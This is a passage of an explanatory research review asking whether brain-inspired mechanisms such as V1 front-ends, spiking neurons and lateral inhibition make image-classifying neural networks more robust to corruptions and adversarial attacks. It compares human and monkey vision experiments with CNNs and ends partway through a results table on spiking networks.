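# Do biologically inspired mechanisms make neural networks more robust to perturbed inputs?

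## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

Artificial neural networks can classify clean photographs about as well as people do, but a slight alteration can make them fail. A *perturbation* is any change to an input that leaves its correct label the same, such as fog laid over a picture of a bus or a pattern of pixel changes too faint to notice. People usually still recognise the bus. The problem became prominent with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random perturbation could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. Many researchers have since tried to bring networks closer to human robustness by building features of the brain into them. Whether this works depends heavily on which things are compared and how hard one tries to make the resulting network fail.

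The usual baseline is a convolutional neural network, or CNN. In each of its layers, small filters slide across the input and respond to local patterns such as edges. Training sets the filters' numerical values, called weights. For each training image, the network outputs a score for every possible label, and a loss function measures the error as a single number. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In this report, a *standard CNN* is a CNN trained this way, with ordinary continuous units and no added robustness method.

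The experiments compare networks that have more biologically inspired mechanisms with networks that have fewer, because even the standard CNN was inspired by biology. According to Nautilus' *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology*, Kunihiko Fukushima built the first CNN in 1980, inspired by findings about how neurons represent visual features such as the orientation of a line.

### The argument from brains

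The case for copying the brain rests on four premises, though papers seldom lay them out:

1. Brains classify images well under perturbation.
2. Standard CNNs do not.
3. Some identifiable feature of brains explains the difference.
4. Engineers can copy that feature into an artificial network, where it will do the same work.

The failure of standard CNNs is the best supported of these. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small CNN to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and a simple one-step attack cut that to 6.4%. Researchers more often assert that brains are robust than demonstrate it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) assume it at the start of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) still starts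 from perturbations "that would not fool an animal". The next section examines whether that is true.

The claim that a particular feature makes brains robust is much less certain than the claim that brains are robust. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges that nobody understands the mechanisms behind robust perception in primates, and Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2021) agree in *Bio-inspired Robustness*. Brains differ from CNNs in their units, wiring, noise and learning, and in how much experience they have learned from. The computational neuroscientist Benjamin Evans told Nautilus that evolution has found creative solutions worth reverse-engineering, which is a reason to study brains but doesn't show which feature matters. In the same article, the computer scientist Zico Kolter doubted that anyone yet knows enough to build a system that way, and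 expected more from training on vastly larger amounts of data. If Kolter is right, copying a mechanism from the brain might add little.

Adding a feature to a CNN and measuring the effect tests the conclusion of this argument but provides little evidence about its premises. A gain can arise for reasons unrelated to brains, and a failure may only mean that the feature was copied poorly or needs the rest of the brain to work. Machiraju and colleagues therefore ask researchers to freeze the new component, or swap in a simpler variant, and see whether the gain disappears. They also want evidence that the component works for the reason that motivated it. For example, if a filter is supposed to help by removing adversarial noise, its designers should show that it does remove the noise.

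### Three senses of "biologically inspired"

*Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes biologically inspired methods as computational analogues of biological processes that common networks lack. The label "biologically inspired" covers at least three different interventions.

Some researchers change how each unit in the network computes. In a spiking neural network (SNN), each unit accumulates input over time and emits an all-or-nothing spike when the total reaches a threshold.

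Others change the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and the fixed operations among them. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues put a fixed block of filters and noise in front of an ordinary CNN. They matched the block to measurements from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision in primates. *ConwayNet* (2026) adds lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours.

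Other studies change the learning rule, often to a local one, which adjusts a connection using only signals available at that connection. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) compares how networks trained with a biologically motivated rule and networks trained with backpropagation perform under adversarial attack.

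Studies can mix these. In one model that Machiraju and colleagues review, the designers trained an ordinary CNN, converted it to spiking units, and then readjusted the weights with a rule based on spike timing, in imitation of sleep. Another model fits none of the three, because its designers used recordings from mouse V1 as an extra constraint when training a conventional network.

Most of the biologically inspired networks compared here are still trained by gradient descent, so a comparison tests gradient training itself only when the learning rule changes. The CNN that follows Dapello and colleagues' V1 block learns by standard methods, and *ConwayNet* trains each network and its plain counterpart with "the same recipe". Spiking networks are harder to train this way because the derivative of a spike threshold is zero almost everywhere. Researchers commonly replace that derivative with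 a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate gradient*, and then train by backpropagation. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) cites work on both surrogate gradients and a spiking form of backpropagation.

Theory also gives a reason not to blame gradient training alone, because the weakness can exist before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that CNNs with random weights usually have damaging perturbations very close to the input. If the input is a vector of d numbers, the perturbation's length need only be of order 1/√d relative to the input's length, and it can be found with a single gradient step on the input. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover every network in use.

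### Corruptions and attacks

A *corruption* is a perturbation that is not designed to fool the model, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The common test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet photographs. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs.

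An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, found by searching for one that makes a particular model err. Adversarial robustness therefore concerns the worst case among changes up to some size limit, ε (epsilon). Size is measured with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of values changed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of ε = 8/255 allows each colour value to move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

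Reported accuracy under attack means little without ε. The weaker L∞ attack that Dapello and colleagues used on ImageNet had ε = 1/1020, a quarter of one 8-bit pixel step. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, uses ε = 4/255 on the same dataset, which is sixteen times larger.

Attackers find these perturbations by turning backpropagation on the image. The calculation that gives the effect of each weight on the loss can also give the effect of each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

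x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves the image back to within ε of the original whenever a step would take it further. Both are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. A black-box attack works without that knowledge.

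### Why resisting noise is not resisting attack

A very simple classifier can show the difference. Its input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. It computes a score by multiplying each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results, and the sign of the score decides the label. The limit is ε = 8/255, about 0.031.

An attacker who knows the weights raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative. Each change shifts the score by only 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts are in the same direction, so the score moves by about 0.96. If a coin toss decides whether each input is raised or lowered, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total shift then grows with the square root of the number of inputs (√3,072 ≈ 55) and is about 0.017, which is one standard deviation.

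Suppose an image has a score of 0.5. The aligned perturbation, with its sign chosen to lower the score, easily flips the label. The random perturbation would need a fluctuation of almost 29 standard deviations to do the same, even though it has the same ε and Euclidean length and differs only in direction. A typical random pattern would have to be 55 times larger to move the score by 0.96, and each pixel would then change by more than the difference between black and white.

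Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. For linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones with gently curving decision boundaries, the random noise needed to change a label is about √d times the smallest adversarial perturbation. They also analyzed cases between random and adversarial noise. For example, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the available dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

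Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the paths from clean images to their FGSM versions and found that they cross many linear regions, which contradicts the idea that a deep network behaves as one linear function near an input. The worked example explains how a network can be robust to noise but vulnerable to attack, but it is a poor model of a deep network's overall behavior.

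The difference between random noise and adversarial perturbations also matters in training. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. A version trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, with ε added or subtracted at each pixel, still misclassified 86.2%. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

*ConwayNet* reports that lateral inhibition raised accuracy under several kinds of random noise by single digits on a wide residual network (a common type of deep CNN). On a different kind of network, it lowered accuracy under shot noise. Results like these do not show how the same networks would perform under PGD.

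### Adversarial training and the scores

The usual strong defence is *adversarial training*, which has no biological motivation. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which they approximate with PGD, and the outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs the attack produces. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed inputs that a model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, the same adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

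Even a long PGD run can overestimate a model's robustness. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, usually lowers accuracy more. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one adversarially robust ImageNet model keeps 48.4% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

The defence has improved considerably since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The best undefended model has 99.5% clean accuracy, so the defended model is still less accurate on clean images. Comparing a biological mechanism with an adversarially trained network is more informative than comparing it with a standard CNN, which is easy to beat on robustness.

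Some papers instead report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of adversarial inputs that fool the model, or the median size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. Papers should report clean accuracy alongside any of these measures, because a model that starts with low accuracy can lose only a little. The same applies to corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a later and more accurate CNN than AlexNet, made about 77% as many errors under corruption. But ResNet-50 had almost no advantage when they measured how far each network's accuracy fell from its own clean score.

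### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack may lower it. The risk of overestimating robustness is greatest with *gradient masking*, where the gradient that the attack follows is missing or misleading, so the attack misses damaging perturbations that exist. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, questioned an early brain-inspired defence on these grounds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference relied on masking, and they broke six completely and one partly.

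The causes of masking they describe resemble features of biological networks. Operations without a usable derivative, such as a spike threshold, cause masking. Randomness inside the model, such as neural noise, also causes it. Feedback loops create long chains of repeated computation, which can make gradients vanish or explode. An off-the-shelf PGD attack may therefore fail on a biological defence for reasons unrelated to robustness, though the defence isn't necessarily a false one.

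A robustness evaluation may be flawed if one step of FGSM does more damage than twenty steps of PGD, if black-box attacks match or beat white-box ones, or if random guessing within ε finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that attack success should rise with ε until the model does no better than chance.

An attacker who suspects gradient masking can often recover a useful gradient. When a model is random, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws of the noise. When a step has no derivative, they leave the forward pass unchanged and replace the step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Surrogate gradients work in much the same way, so anyone who has used them to train a spiking network can also use them to try to attack it.

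## How well brains and human observers withstand perturbed images

Researchers have tested how well brains classify perturbed images by showing people and networks the same corrupted pictures. People were much more accurate in 2017 and 2018, but the largest models have since caught up on most distortions. There is much less evidence on adversarial perturbations, because the strongest attacks need information that nobody has about a brain.

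### People against early networks

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people recruited online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Some images had Gaussian blur and others Gaussian noise, each at five strengths, and participants had unlimited viewing time. They scored 92.9% on clean images, about as well as the three networks tested. On distorted images, participants did much better than the networks, even after Dodge and Karam fine-tuned each network (trained it further) on the same kind of distortion.

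Unlimited viewing may have helped people, since they could move their eyes around the image and compare it with labelled examples on the screen. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam ran a second experiment that cut the viewing time to 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. They also made the task easier by having the eight participants choose among categories such as butterflies and elephants. Participants scored 99.3% on clean images, and on distorted images they still did far better than networks trained only on clean ones. Fine-tuned networks nearly matched them and fell behind only at the strongest distortions. Because viewing time and difficulty both changed, it's unclear which shrank the gap. Dodge and Karam note that colour alone might be enough to identify such simple categories.

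Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, ran a more controlled comparison. Participants in a darkened laboratory saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise, and then picked one of 16 everyday categories. The noise patch was there to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks had no feedback connections. In one condition, each pixel moved up or down by a random amount, at most a tenth of the range from black to white. Accuracy changed as follows:

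| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on noise-free images but lost about half its accuracy when noise was added. The networks' errors were also unevenly distributed across categories. Under stronger noise, AlexNet labeled 92% of all images "bottle", while people continued to guess a range of categories.

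A year later, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. People and networks did about equally well when the images lost their colour or had their colours swapped for the opposite ones. People were slightly ahead at low contrast, and well ahead on noise, blur, rotation and "eidolons", images scrambled by computer to loosely imitate peripheral vision. People handled eidolons well even though hardly anyone has practised on them, so a lifetime of practice with rain, snow and fog probably doesn't fully explain their advantage.

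In the most informative experiment of the 2018 work, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the skill didn't transfer. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Training on eight kinds of image at once hardly helped with a ninth. When one of these two noises was left out of training, accuracy on it was 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

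So in 2018, people's advantage was that they coped better with distortions they had never seen. That is a good reason to look for a general mechanism in the brain. Geirhos and colleagues proposed local gain control as one candidate, in which neurons scale their responses to the surrounding contrast, but their experiments did not test it.

### What larger models changed

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 90 observers, 17 sets of altered images and 52 models. Observers again saw each image for 200 milliseconds. This time the best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, heavily blurred images, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

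Most of the improvement came from training data. A standard ResNet-50 trained on about a million ImageNet photographs averaged 55.9% across the sets, while a ResNet-50 trained using 940 million images averaged 67.7%. The two had the same architecture but different training methods, so data may not account for the whole difference. A vision transformer (a network that replaces convolution with a mechanism for relating distant parts of the image) trained on 14 million images reached 73.3%, which was above the human average. The best model, Noisy Student, used 300 million images and reached 82.9%. In a regression across all the models, dataset size had a clear effect on accuracy. Whether the model was a transformer or a CNN had no significant effect of its own, but it interacted with dataset size.

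Geirhos and colleagues called this "intellectually disappointing", given how many ideas neuroscience had offered for changing the architecture. They also found that resistance to adversarial attacks did not help with corrupted images. Across five versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, average accuracy on these images, if anything, fell, from 54.5% without adversarial training to 50.1% at the strongest setting.

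However, models trained on large web datasets may do well on ImageNet-C because they have seen the same corruptions in training. Pictures scraped from the web include blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in a widely used web dataset. They then designed six distortions that are very unlikely to appear there. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Nineteen people classified these images in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

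On mosaics, vertical lines and a "glitch" effect, the best model and the best person did about equally well, although people beat every model at the strongest setting of the vertical lines. On stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark patches, the best model did far better. Li and colleagues picked the best of 58 models separately for each distortion, which somewhat favors the models, but they also picked the best person each time. The test was hard enough that one large vision transformer, which scored 99.8% on the undistorted images, scored only 24.6% on those with stickers.

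Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models recognise things in the same way. To compare their mistakes, both groups of researchers used error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. In the 2021 experiments, Noisy Student's consistency with people was 0.17, lower than the 0.21 of the much less accurate ResNet-50. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 and suspect that the models use background pixels, among other cues. Evidently, a network can become as robust to corruptions as a person without its pattern of errors becoming much more human.

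More recent work is consistent with this, though it compares people and models on other tasks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many such corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers 11 such models and 42 corruptions, and reports that robustness does not simply follow from the number of parameters.

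People still clearly outperform models on some visual tasks that involve no corruption in this sense. In *GestaltBench* (2026), observers must combine scattered local cues into a whole. Two people averaged 66.7% on a set of 60 items, while GPT-5.5 scored 18.3% and the best of three models scored 30%. Two people are a very small sample, and the best model beat the human average on one family of items in the wider benchmark. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that even GPT-6-Astra, the best model it tested, trails people on visual tasks they find easy. The model struggled mainly with locating things in an image and did much better at telling fine details apart.

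People are much more robust to corruptions than the usual baseline, a standard CNN trained on ImageNet, but they are no longer clearly more robust than the best models. Those models became more robust without imitating the brain any more closely than the baseline does.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Corruptions are easy to show to people, but an adversarial perturbation has to be tailored to the system under attack. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, found a way to tailor perturbations to living neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They treat IT as roughly equivalent to a network's last layer before the output.

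For each site i, they defined sensitivity as the largest change in response that any perturbation δ of limited size can cause:

sᵢ(x, ε) = maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ) |

Here rᵢ(x) is the site's response to image x. Neurons fire in spikes per second, and artificial units output numbers on an arbitrary scale, so the two need a common measure. Guo and colleagues averaged the sensitivity over images and divided by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many different clean images:

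s̃ᵢ(ε) = (average over x of sᵢ(x, ε)) / σᵢ

A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation found changes the site's response by about as much as that response typically varies from one photograph to another.

The perturbations were small, with L2 limits (ε) between 1 and 10. An L2 length of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by about two-thirds of one 8-bit step. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a bigger change, with an L2 length of √3, or 1.73. When 50 people compared clean images with versions perturbed at ε = 1, they detected the difference 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

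Finding the worst perturbation requires a gradient, which recordings from neurons don't provide. Guo and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an extra layer to predict the response at each of the 21 sites. Each day, they ran PGD on this model to find the perturbations predicted to most raise or lower each site's response. The monkey then looked at a fixed point for about five hours while clean and perturbed images appeared in shuffled order for 100 milliseconds each. Overnight, the researchers retrained the model on the recorded responses, then used it to attack a new set of images the next day. They continued this cycle for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the change in response they could produce at ε = 1 grew by a factor of 2.7.

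The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive to the attacks than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, which shifted by more than ten times their normal variation. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. Every recorded site was vulnerable, and successful perturbations existed close to most of the images checked.

The attacks could also make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as to images from its most preferred one. This took a perturbation of length 2.5 at one site and 4.0 on average. At a length of 10, the attacked images drove sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, and usually looked nothing like those categories.

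The neurons are probably more sensitive than measured. The attack on them relied on an imperfect model, whereas the attack on the artificial units was white-box and kept the best of 100 random starts. Guo and colleagues also averaged cautiously. Because noise in a recording can look like a response to the perturbation, they counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction their model had predicted, and subtracted it otherwise. A better attack would widen the gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained units. It would also shrink the neurons' tenfold advantage over the standard ResNet-50, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

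These results don't show that the monkey would have misrecognised any image, because its only task was to keep its eyes still and the researchers measured one site at a time. An animal's decision presumably draws on many neurons, and a perturbation designed to change one neuron's response may barely affect the others, leaving the decision unchanged. But small changes across many neurons could also add up to an error, even if each neuron is fairly insensitive, just as 3,072 tiny shifts flipped the label in the simple classifier described earlier because they all pushed in the same direction.

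Guo and colleagues also showed each image for only 100 milliseconds and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared, so any correction that the brain makes after that would not show up. They suggest two explanations for why perception seems robust when the neurons behind it are not: either some mechanism in the wider population or further downstream corrects the errors, or primate recognition is less robust than people assume.

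### Images that mislead people

A few experiments have tried to change what people report seeing. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made adversarial images for a group of ordinary networks and showed them briefly to people, whose answers shifted. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) report in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* that this worked only under severe time limits, with viewing so brief that people got just 65% of the unmodified images right when guessing would give 50%. The perturbations were also large. Guo and colleagues convert their size to an L2 length of 48.7, almost five times the largest perturbation they used in their own experiments on neurons.

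Yuan and colleagues gave people at least a second to look at each image and several seconds to answer. They altered photographs of human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patches of noise to look like human faces. They made some alterations by blending the picture with an example from the target category. They made others by attacking a network fitted to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in a monkey, which they used as a substitute for the brain. They then tested the images on neurons in two monkeys and on people recruited online.

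Attacks based on monkey neurons worked best at making people mistake human faces for monkey faces. At the strongest setting, the best of these attacks changed people's answers for 64% of images. Blur, noise and other untargeted damage of the same size changed at most 14% of answers, so degradation alone doesn't explain the effect. A classifier that used the monkeys' neural activity was harder to fool, and labeled at most 21% of the altered human faces as monkeys. Adversarial images made for ordinary CNNs had almost no effect on either species.

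Yuan and colleagues measured each change as a mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between pixel values. Fooling people half the time took an MSE of about 750 for human faces, and fooling the CNNs took 2.1. For monkey faces the figures were 550 and 4.3. The MSEs for people were over 100 times those for the CNNs, but squaring exaggerates the difference. Measured by Euclidean length, people withstood changes about 11 to 19 times larger than the CNNs did. Yuan and colleagues add that their ratio is probably too high, because it is much easier to optimise an attack on a CNN than on a primate.

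The advantage disappeared when the starting image was noise. People readily saw faces in it. The most effective methods fooled them about 60% of the time at the weakest setting, while the CNNs were fooled only at an MSE of over 5,000. The tests weren't equivalent, since people only had to say whether there was a face, while the CNNs had to rank "human face" above a thousand other labels. Still, the result shows that people also make characteristic errors.

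It is also unclear whether these images count as adversarial, because an adversarial perturbation must leave the correct label unchanged, and people decide the correct label for photographs. If most people with time to look call an altered face a monkey's, perhaps it has become a picture of a monkey. Guo and colleagues point out that beyond an L2 length of about 20, an attacker can change people's answers just by pasting in part of another object. Yuan and colleagues' perturbations have lengths between 21 and 43. In their defence, even the nearest real monkey face in their collection was much further than that from a typical human face. Showing images briefly avoids part of the problem, because people's unhurried answers can serve as the correct labels for judging their hurried ones.

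### Why nobody can run a white-box attack on a person

A white-box attack requires knowing every weight in the network, and nobody has the equivalent information about a human brain. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the ability to search systematically for adversarial images that fool people is very limited, and that nobody therefore knows how to compare human and machine robustness to attack quantitatively.

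In principle, an attacker could estimate the gradient from a person's behaviour by changing one value in the image at a time and watching the response. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At 2.2 seconds per trial, as in Geirhos and colleagues' laboratory, testing every value once would take about 92 hours and allow only a single step of PGD. That step would also be poor, because people report a category rather than a finely graded score, so a tiny change to one value would almost never alter their answer. Their answers also vary from one trial to the next. Random search is no better, since random directions are much weaker than adversarial ones.

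The remaining option is to attack a model of the brain and hope that the result transfers, as Guo and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues did. The quality of such an attack depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues' model explained about 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses to new images, and similar models poorly predicted responses to categories of images they had not been fitted to. Guo and colleagues' attack grew much stronger over a few days of refitting, so an early result would have made the neurons look considerably more robust than they were.

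Human robust accuracy is therefore unknown at any given ε. People have been tested with nothing stronger than transferred attacks, and passing such tests would not be enough to establish that a network is robust. The human results are still some evidence, because transferred attacks often fool ordinary CNNs, but they don't show whether people would be more accurate than an adversarially trained network under equally strong attacks. Guo and colleagues suggest narrowing the uncertainty by running their loop on people, which would mean showing them the images, recording their judgements, refitting the model and attacking again.

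## Spiking neurons: how thresholds, leak and spike coding could absorb a perturbation

If the input to a unit in a standard CNN shifts slightly, the unit's output usually does too, and the change passes to the next layer. Neurons in the brain mostly communicate by spikes, which either happen or don't, so a change too small to add, remove or move a spike never reaches the next neuron. But a tiny change can also push a neuron past its threshold and cause an extra spike, which weakens the inference many researchers have made that spiking neural networks are inherently robust.

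### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual model is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron. It has one internal quantity, the membrane potential U, which rises with input and drains away over time:

τ · dU/dt = −U + I(t)

Here I is the input current, and a larger τ means slower draining. Simulations divide time into steps and do three things at each one:

1. Add the new input: U[t] = λ · U[t−1] + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ[t]
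2. Fire if the potential has reached the threshold V: S[t] = 1 if U[t] ≥ V, otherwise 0
3. Reset after a spike: U[t] ← U[t] − V · S[t]

The inputs xᵢ have weights wᵢ, and λ is the share of the old potential that remains after each step. With λ = 1 there is no leak, and the model is a plain integrate-and-fire neuron. After a spike, some versions reset the potential to a fixed value instead of subtracting the threshold. Lu, Ding and Yu (2026) subtract the threshold in *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, so the neuron keeps any excess potential and may fire again sooner.

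Take a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1, and feed it the same input for four steps:

| Input at each step | Potential at steps 1 to 4, before any reset | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60, 1.20, 0.80, 1.40 | 2 |
| 0.63 | 0.63, 1.26, 0.89, 1.52 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 0.74, 1.48, 1.22, 0.96 | 2 |
| 0.76 | 0.76, 1.52, 1.28, 1.04 | 3 |

The number of spikes is four times the input, rounded down. Raising the input from 0.60 to 0.63 leaves the count at two. Raising it from 0.74 to 0.76, a smaller change, adds a third spike and increases the firing rate from 0.50 to 0.75 spikes per step.

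These two effects cancel on average. Suppose many such neurons receive inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker raises every input by 8/255, or about 0.031. The boundaries are 0.25 apart, so about one neuron in eight gains a spike and the rest don't change. Each spike gained raises that neuron's rate by 0.25, eight times as much as its input rose, so the average rise is still 0.031. Because the change is now concentrated in an eighth of the neurons, its Euclidean length nearly triples. Rounding helps if most inputs sit well inside a step, as the black background of a handwritten digit does, but does harm if an attacker can find the inputs near a boundary.

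The leak reduces the effect of older input. After 100 steps, an input has 37% of its original effect if λ is 0.99, and less than 1% if λ is 0.95. This could help against a brief disturbance. But a network given a perturbed photograph usually receives the same pixels at every step, so the leak reduces the perturbation no faster than the rest of the image.

Leak makes firing rarer. Under a constant input x, the potential climbs towards x/(1 − λ), so an input below (1 − λ)V never causes a spike. With λ = 0.95 and a threshold of 1, the cut-off is 0.05, and a perturbation of 0.031 on an otherwise silent input would cause no spikes. Above the cut-off, the leak only moves the boundaries between spike counts. In the four-step example, λ = 0.9 shifts the boundary between two and three spikes from 0.75 to about 0.79. Inputs of 0.74 and 0.76 now give the same count, but 0.78 and 0.80 give different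 counts.

### From pixels to spikes

An image has to enter the network somehow, and the choice of input code turns out to matter a great deal. Consider a pixel with brightness 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, shown for ten steps:

- A *Poisson code* draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and emits a spike if the number is below 0.6. The pixel produces about six spikes at random times.
- A *direct code* feeds the value 0.6 into the first layer at every step, so spikes begin only inside the network.
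- A *time-to-first-spike code* emits a single spike at step (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4. Brighter pixels fire earlier.

In *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2023) added a synchronised rate code, in which the pixel fires from step 4 until the end.

Timing codes also round their input. Lu and colleagues use one on features from a trained first layer. A feature of value x produces a spike at step (1 − x)T, rounded up, where T is the number of steps. With four steps, values of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.74 all produce a spike at step 2, while 0.76 produces one at step 1, so the boundary is at 0.75, as in the table.

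The Poisson code adds randomness as well as rounding. Over 100 steps, the measured rate of a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than a perturbation of 0.031. Over 2,500 steps, it is 0.01. This comparison somewhat overstates the code's protection, because random errors in different pixels tend to cancel, while an attacker chooses changes that add up.

### Random input and a small advantage

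Later papers most often build on the comparison in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020). It used small VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. Each architecture had three versions with similar clean accuracy. The first was an ordinary network. The second used an ordinary network's weights in neurons without leak, with thresholds set so that firing rates imitated the original units, and took 2,500 steps per image. The third started as a converted network and was trained further with a surrogate gradient, using a slight leak (λ = 0.99) and only 100 or 200 steps. Both spiking versions received Poisson input.

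The attacks had an L∞ limit of ε = 8/255, and PGD took seven steps. In the white-box tests, the attacker followed each network's own gradient. For the spiking networks, the attacker used a surrogate gradient through the thresholds and replaced the random input spikes with their average. In the black-box tests, the attacker used the gradient of another ordinary network with the same architecture. Each cell below gives the ordinary network's result first and the further-trained spiking network's second.

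| | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 89.3% | 1.8% / 3.8% | 9.3% / 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 86.1% | 1.9% / 4.9% | 41.5% / 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 67.1% / 64.4% | 8.5% / 6.3% | 15.6% / 16.5% |

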